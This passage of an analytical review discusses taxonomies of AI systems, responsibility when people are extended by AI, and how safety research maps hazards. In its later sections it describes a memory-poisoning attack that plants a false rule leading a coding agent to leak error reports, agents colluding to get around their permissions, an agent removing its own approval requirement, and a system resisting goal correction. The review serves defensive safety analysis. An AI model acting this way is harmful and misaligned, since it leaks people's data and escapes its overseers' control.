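Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the system's lack of autonomy "crucial" to treating the translator's case as an extension rather than a collaboration. Telakivi and colleagues likewise describe extenders as non-autonomous parts of a larger system, made up of the person and the device, that is autonomous as a whole. This seems to exclude an assistant that works overnight on an instruction.

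But both the original thesis and the 2019 paper contain examples that don't fit this requirement. Clark and Chalmers thought a person's beliefs could be stored partly in a secretary, an accountant or a long-term partner, all of whom can act by themselves. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also accept that a parent can extend a child. In their later chapter, they say relying on an AI extender is more like relying on another person than like using a notebook, because extenders can do things, such as recognise speech, that used to require another person.

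These examples make more sense if the requirement applies to a particular task rather than to everything the extender can do. An accountant who answers a question about last year's tax while the client works out a budget is serving as the client's memory. But when the same accountant spends a week preparing the tax return, the client has handed over the job and isn't using the accountant to think.

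An AI assistant can change roles in the same way. Suppose a programmer uses a coding system all afternoon, asking it to complete lines, explain errors and recall how other parts of the program work. The programmer reads each reply and decides what to do next, so this is close to *A*[*E*]. In the evening the programmer tells it to rewrite a whole module overnight. The two don't interact for eight hours, and the programmer's thinking doesn't depend on what the system is doing. This is closer to *A* ← *E*, like the service that translates whole texts. If the two had divided the module between them and settled disagreements as they went, it would be *A* + *E*.

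In the terms of the 2019 paper, an assistant that acts alone for hours is not an extender during those hours, even if it is one for the rest of the day. A supporter of the broader view might answer that short breaks don't matter, since Otto is still extended when he is in the shower. But the notebook does nothing while Otto showers, and what he reads afterwards is what he put there, whereas the coding system makes hundreds of decisions overnight that the programmer hasn't considered. The product's name doesn't settle whether the system is an extender. The removal condition doesn't either, because the programmer would also lose the benefit of the overnight work if the system were removed.

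Close coupling doesn't guarantee that the person stays in charge, either. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Reko, a busy father who uses an assistant to plan his day. It schedules his tasks, suggests replies to his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. After a while he feels that the device is making the choices, not him. Unlike an agent that runs overnight, the assistant never acts without him, but it has gradually taken over his decisions.

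### Who is responsible for what an extended person does?

Telakivi and colleagues argue that whether a person extended by an AI system is responsible for the result depends on how the system affects the person. The person may not be responsible in the way a carpenter is responsible for what he does with a hammer. They adopt three common conditions for being a moral agent, someone who can be held responsible: the person must be able to make free choices, to consider what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and to be motivated and able to act on the conclusion. They then describe six imaginary devices that help or harm these abilities.

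| Condition | A device that helps | A device that harms |
|---|---|---|
| Making free choices | Smart clothing helps Mari, who has borderline personality disorder, to control her impulses | Reko's assistant gradually makes his decisions for him |
| Considering moral reasons | A helmet tells Riku, who has difficulty reading emotions, when he has upset someone | A memory enhancer feeds Jari vivid scenes that never happened |
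| Being motivated to act | A device monitors Lisa, who is depressed, and gives her chemicals that increase her motivation | A "moral enhancer" tells Sari the right thing to do until she stops caring about it herself |

With the helmet, Riku becomes responsible for how he treats people in situations where he previously had an excuse. Jari becomes less responsible because he is reasoning from false memories he has no reason to doubt. The cases are thought experiments, although some of the devices are close to existing technology. They show how an extender could change a person's responsibility, but not how often this happens.

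Telakivi and colleagues note that they treat helpful and harmful devices differently. They count a person and a helpful device together as the moral agent, but when a device harms, they count only the person as the agent and say the device is holding that person back. They argue that the abilities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent, so whatever supplies those abilities can count as part of the agent.

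This has an odd result for a device that works only some of the time. Riku's helmet would be part of the agent on Monday if it read a colleague's face correctly, but not on Tuesday if it misread the same face. People also misremember things, and nobody says their memory stops being part of them each time. It would be more consistent to draw the boundary by how closely a device is coupled to its user, then ask separately whether it worked and whether the user could have known. Telakivi and colleagues cite other philosophers who think the main questions about responsibility and privacy stay the same wherever people draw the boundary.

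Responsibility for a harmful device can also start earlier, with the decision to use it. Someone who buys Sari's moral enhancer knowing the risks is in a different position from someone whose employer requires one. Telakivi and colleagues think people should be able to stop using such a device, but warn that stopping may be difficult if the device is addictive or if the abilities it replaced have weakened. They hold the user responsible in some cases and the designer in others.

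Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry that companies will use the idea of extended people to avoid responsibility and get around laws. Software licences usually put responsibility on the user, and a company that calls its product an extender could do the same. If a law forbids an autonomous system from doing a job, an employer might add a person who does little more than approve what the system decides. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that someone could evade a ban on autonomous weapons this way. The notation would help only if someone checked what the person actually does, because a company could record a person who approves a target every two seconds as *A*[*E*] when the arrangement is closer to *A* ← *E*.

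It also matters who controls the extender. Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, whose glasses label objects, recognise her family and help her find her way home. A company that withdrew the glasses because she could no longer pay would be taking away something that works like part of her memory. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Losing the glasses would harm Helen whether or not her mind literally extends into them, because she can't get home without them.

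The Polish colonoscopy study shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. Suppose a doctor who has worked with AI for months misses an adenoma on a day without it. The doctor meets all three of Telakivi and colleagues' conditions and did the examination alone, so none of the blame can be assigned to a device used in it. But if using the AI had weakened the doctor's attention, and the hospital had introduced it without checking how staff performed when it was switched off, the hospital would also be partly responsible.

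## Does classifying AI systems help to find safety problems?

Sorting AI systems into kinds could help people find safety problems by showing researchers which kinds they have neglected, and by reminding someone inspecting a system what tends to go wrong with others like it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues were mainly interested in neglected research when they drew up their list of ten artefacts in 2020, and in the same paper they used it to map what safety researchers had studied.

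### A map of safety research

The researchers took their documents from AI Topics, an archive that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence runs. Of about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, about 11,000 were research papers and most of the rest were media articles. They matched keywords to 14 techniques, 10 artefacts and 22 safety issues. For example, "perceptron" counted towards neural networks and "classifier" towards estimators. The researchers then used over 100 safety keywords to pick out about 21,000 documents related to safety, of which only about 1,500 were research papers.

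Safety researchers seemed to turn to each artefact or technique some years after other AI researchers did.

| Artefact or technique | Prominent in AI research | Prominent in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors, such as expert systems | Late 1980s | Early 1990s |
| Agents | Late 1990s | Early 2000s |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s |
| Planning and scheduling | Late 1990s | A few years later |

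Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated the lag at about five years. They concluded that safety researchers were reacting to whatever had become popular, whereas engineers in other fields more often consider safety from the start.

They also counted how many safety papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each issue alongside each artefact or technique. Agents appeared with by far the widest range of issues. Reliability and robustness was the most common issue overall, and appeared with many artefacts. Other combinations appeared in few papers. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system, appeared only with neural networks. The confinement problem, or how to keep a system within its limits, appeared mostly with optimisers, organisms and extractors.

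The paper recommends that safety researchers state which issues, artefacts and techniques they cover, which they leave out, and why.

### What the keywords can show

The words "drones" and "privacy" may appear in unrelated sentences of a paper, so finding both does not show that drones threaten privacy. Some keywords also fit more than one artefact. For example, "decision-making" counted towards estimators, although agents make decisions too. One of the study's more surprising results was that "problem shift" (coping with a new context) appeared mainly with knowledge representation. The researchers suggest that this may have happened because they grouped the keywords "distributional shift", a term from machine learning, and "belief revision", a term from knowledge representation.

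A missing connection is also hard to interpret. The issue may not arise for that artefact, or researchers may have neglected it, used other words for it, or published in places that the archive did not cover. The study found little safety work on reinforcement learning, and none that connected it with safe exploration (learning by trial and error without causing damage). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that AI Topics may not have included the right publications.

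A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), suggests that this was at least part of the explanation. It analysed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. Safe reinforcement learning was one of four main clusters of terms. However, some of these papers are newer than the 2020 study, and "reinforcement learning" was one of the search terms, so the review can't show how much the earlier study missed.

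The evidence for a five-year lag is also limited. The 1,500 safety papers average about 31 a year over 48 years, and the early 1990s probably had far fewer, so a handful of papers could have moved a peak. The "research" category also included magazines such as *New Scientist*. The researchers measured each artefact's share of mentions, which can rise because interest in other artefacts falls. Even if safety work on agents peaked later than other work on agents, it may have started at the same time.

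The map also depends on what its makers counted as a safety issue. Discrimination isn't among the 22 categories, so the map has no place for a loan classifier that unfairly rejects applicants of one race. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar gap in 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This is partly because Silva's definitions assigned research on discrimination to "AI ethics". But Silva based the definition of safety on the one institutions now use, and argues that this definition is itself the problem.

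### Did the lag continue?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the five-year lag had held, related safety research would have become prominent around 2027, but safety research as a whole grew much sooner. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
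|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

Silva found similar growth at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a much larger database of publications, reports an especially big jump in 2023.

These surveys count all safety research, so they don't show how much of it concerned chat models. The largest topic in the LessWrong count was interpretability, which matters for many kinds of system. Safety research on systems that converse may also have lagged longer than it seems when the lag is measured from the release of ChatGPT, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues already described personal assistants as ubiquitous in 2020.

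The evidence about language-model agents is more direct. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) dates the start of security research on these agents to 2023, the same year developers began to deploy models that could use tools, so security researchers did not wait five years. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found rapid growth from 2023. However, Chu included only papers about agents built on language models, so the review could not have found much earlier work.

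Other issues took longer to attract research. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews studies of how an assistant built for one user affects other people, such as a colleague whose messages it summarises. It covers two studies from 2023, three from 2024, 15 from 2025 and 38 from 2026 (up to September).

Research on the safety of many interacting agents is still scarce. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none that was mainly about multi-agent safety. In the LessWrong count, this was the main topic of only 45 of 2,328 safety papers. Both surveys gave each paper a single topic, so they may have missed some that dealt with multiple agents in passing. According to the 2020 study,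 multi-agent systems were already a popular subject in AI around 2000, so the lag here was much longer than five years. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on multi-agent safety, and two years later about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

The lag therefore seems to depend on the problem as well as the kind of system. One possible reason is that a security researcher can attack a new product on the day it comes out, while effects on other people or among thousands of agents may appear only after many people use the product.

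### Three issues for three kinds of system

The 2020 study counted papers but did not work out what each issue means for each artefact, although its authors thought case studies of this would be valuable. The table below works this out for three issues and three artefacts. The analysis is original and based on the definitions rather than taken from the study. Interruption means stopping a system while it is running. Confinement means keeping its effects within set limits. Responsibility means deciding who must answer for harm, and the closest of the study's 22 categories is "trust, transparency and accountability".

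| Issue | Agent | Swarm | Extender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Stop one system without leaving its task in a dangerous state | Stop every unit, including any that take over from the others | Stop the system without stranding the person who relies on it |
| Confinement | Limit what the system can sense and change | Also limit what the units can pass to one another | Also consider what the person will do with the output |
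| Responsibility | Find out who authorised the action | Find out which units contributed, and for whom each one acted | Find out how far the system shaped the person's decision |

An agent is centralised, so an operator can stop it in one place. But it also interacts with its environment, which stays as the agent left it. If someone stops a coding system halfway through moving a company's files, half of them may be on each server. A swarm consists of independent units, and the operator has to stop them all. A drone fleet that closes the gap when one drone fails will also close it when the operator switches one off, so the same feature makes the fleet both reliable and harder to stop. An extender is coupled to a person, whose abilities change the moment it stops. A driver-assistance system that turns itself off in a sharp bend may leave the driver too little time to react.

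Confining an agent mostly means restricting its permissions, which may not be enough for a swarm. Suppose one software agent can read customer records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the records while each stays within its permissions. A person who uses an extender can carry its effects past any technical barrier. For example, a memory assistant with no internet connection can still harm its owner by telling her that she hasn't taken her medicine when she has.

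Responsibility for an agent's action starts with the principal who gave it authority and the people who set its permissions. The units in a swarm may have different principals, and actions that were each reasonable can combine to cause harm, so an investigator needs a record of the messages between units as well as a log of what each one did. An extender works with a person, so the investigator has to ask whether that person could have noticed a mistake and was free to ignore the extender's advice.

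People are most likely to overlook the case where an extender is interrupted. Safety researchers often ask whether a system would resist being switched off. Switching off Helen's glasses could leave her lost, even though the glasses wouldn't resist.

The table can't show how likely any of these problems is, and someone else might fill it in differently. Each cell also follows from a single feature in the definition, such as whether control is centralised or whether a person depends on the system, so people might be able to look for those features directly without first sorting systems into kinds.

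### Listing properties instead

A year before the mapping study, most of the same researchers had tried that approach. In their 2019 survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues listed ten properties that researchers already knew or strongly suspected to affect safety:

- properties of the system itself: whether people can understand its goals and behaviour, whether it persists, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself;
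- effects of the environment on the system: whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can alter its own code or reward, whether it can change its inputs and outputs, and whether an operator can intervene;
- effects of the system on the environment: whether it can have a physical impact, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm.

A system that persists, meaning that it runs for a long time without a reset, has more time to drift from its design, meet conditions that its developers did not expect, or carry out a long plan that its operator overlooks. A system with a model of itself can predict what would happen if it changed its own goals or abilities, so it can include such changes in its plans. The model can also be wrong, as when a robot misjudges the reach of its arm. Openness to intervention covers both stopping a system and correcting its goals, and a system might allow itself to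 be stopped but work against correction of its goals.

The survey then covers a much broader range of properties that might matter, including how people supervise a system and whether it can change after testing. Its authors don't claim that the list is complete, and say it does not fully cover performance, autonomy or generality. Burden and colleagues proposed a shorter set of measures that covers some of what is missing. According to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), they argue that a system's generality, its capability and how much control people have over it determine the scope of its safety problems.

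### One coding system, two methods

Suppose a company's programmers use a coding system that has terminal access and saves notes between sessions. Classified by kind, the system is an agent when it works alone and an extender when a programmer relies on it throughout the day. The table, which is also original analysis, compares what each method would lead an inspector to check.

| Possible problem | Sorting by kind | Listing the 2019 properties |
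|---|---|---|
| It deletes a live database | Caught, because an agent acts on its environment | Partly caught, because the question about impact concerns physical harm |
| A false note from one session misleads it weeks later | Missed, because an agent may or may not have a lasting memory | Caught by persistence |
| It changes its own settings so that it no longer needs approval | Missed, because the definition doesn't mention self-modification | Caught by the questions about self-modification and access to its own code |
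| Programmers lose skills and can't work when it fails | Caught, but only if the inspector also classes it as an extender | Partly caught, because the survey discusses close coupling with people but not lost skills |

The false note is a realistic danger. Chu describes how an attacker could write a document that an agent finds during an ordinary web search and stores in its long-term memory. Weeks later, the stored text could affect an unrelated task. For example, the coding system might save a false company rule about sending error reports to an outside address, and follow it the next time a test fails. Stopping and restarting the system wouldn't remove the note. An otherwise identical system with no memory between sessions would not have this weakness, although both are agents.

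Checking a system's properties finds more problems here than identifying its kind, because the properties are closer to the causes of harm, but they are also harder to use. Even if each of the ten properties had only a yes-or-no answer, there would be 1,024 combinations, far too many to study one by one. A kind groups properties that often occur together, which makes it easier to apply lessons from one system to another. Outsiders may also be unable to check the properties. They can usually tell from an advertisement that a product is an agent, but not whether it can change its own settings. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for more than half of its safety fields.

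An inspector could therefore use the kind of system to draw up an initial list of possible problems, then correct the list using the system's properties. For example, if a company calls a system a chatbot but it can write to a database, the inspector should check what it might write there.

### Do newer taxonomies find more?

Many researchers have published risk taxonomies for agents since 2025, and several of these taxonomies combine kinds of agent with properties of agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sorts agents into seven kinds, including coding assistants, physical agents and agents that carry out financial transactions. The kinds overlap, because one is "tool-using agents" and most coding assistants use tools. The framework gives coding assistants extra treatment because of their place in the software supply chain, their direct access to systems, and their ability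 to write things that computers can run. These are all properties, and another kind of agent that had them would need the same treatment.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), designed for audits, has a separate category for agentic AI that covers both the actions of single agents and failures between several agents. Few of the frameworks compared with it covered these risks, and those that did all dated from 2025 or 2026. The comparison shows a gap in the guidance auditors use, but not how often the risks occur.

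*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) started from an existing list of ways group behaviour can emerge and examined which could be dangerous. It then used two scenarios, about electricity grids and social welfare, to build a taxonomy of risks. This is a direct attempt to find new hazards by considering one kind of system. Its claim that earlier research had largely overlooked these risks seems too strong, since Hammond and colleagues had published a long report on multi-agent risks earlier that year.

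Other taxonomies do not sort by kind of system. *AgentDoG* (2026) classifies each risk by where it comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. In the case of the false note, the source is a web page, the failure is that the agent trusts it, and the harm is a leak of company data. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) uses seven areas of risk, such as data leaks and poor output, to guide automated tests. It gives an agent a score from 0 to 1 in each area and combines them in a weighted sum:

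R(A) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the agent's score in area *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that area. Like the sum of the levels in an agentic profile, the total can hide which area has the problem, so anyone looking for problems should check the separate scores.

Chu's review gives some of the better evidence that a classification can reveal neglected problems. It divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tools, and attacks into four groups by how quickly they take effect, which makes 28 combinations. Chu found no published defence for seven of them. Three of those seven had documented attacks, so they are real gaps, but the other four may be combinations that attackers can't use or haven't tried. None of the benchmarks in the review tested attacks that develop across sessions, such as the false note. Chu classified all the papers alone and warns that any count could be off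 by one, so some of the seven may have a published defence after all.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) asked 45 workers in ten job roles to evaluate the risks in 450 scenarios where an AI agent did part of their work. The study concluded that most risks came from how agents and people worked together, so an inspector who examined only the agent could miss them. Because the workers were given the scenarios, their answers can show whether those risks seem realistic, but not whether the taxonomy would have helped them think of the risks themselves.

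Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same AI system to several teams of inspectors. Some teams would get a list of kinds of AI system, some a list of properties, and some no list. The researchers would then count the real problems each team found. They would have to confirm each problem by testing the system, because a longer list could also lead to more false alarms.
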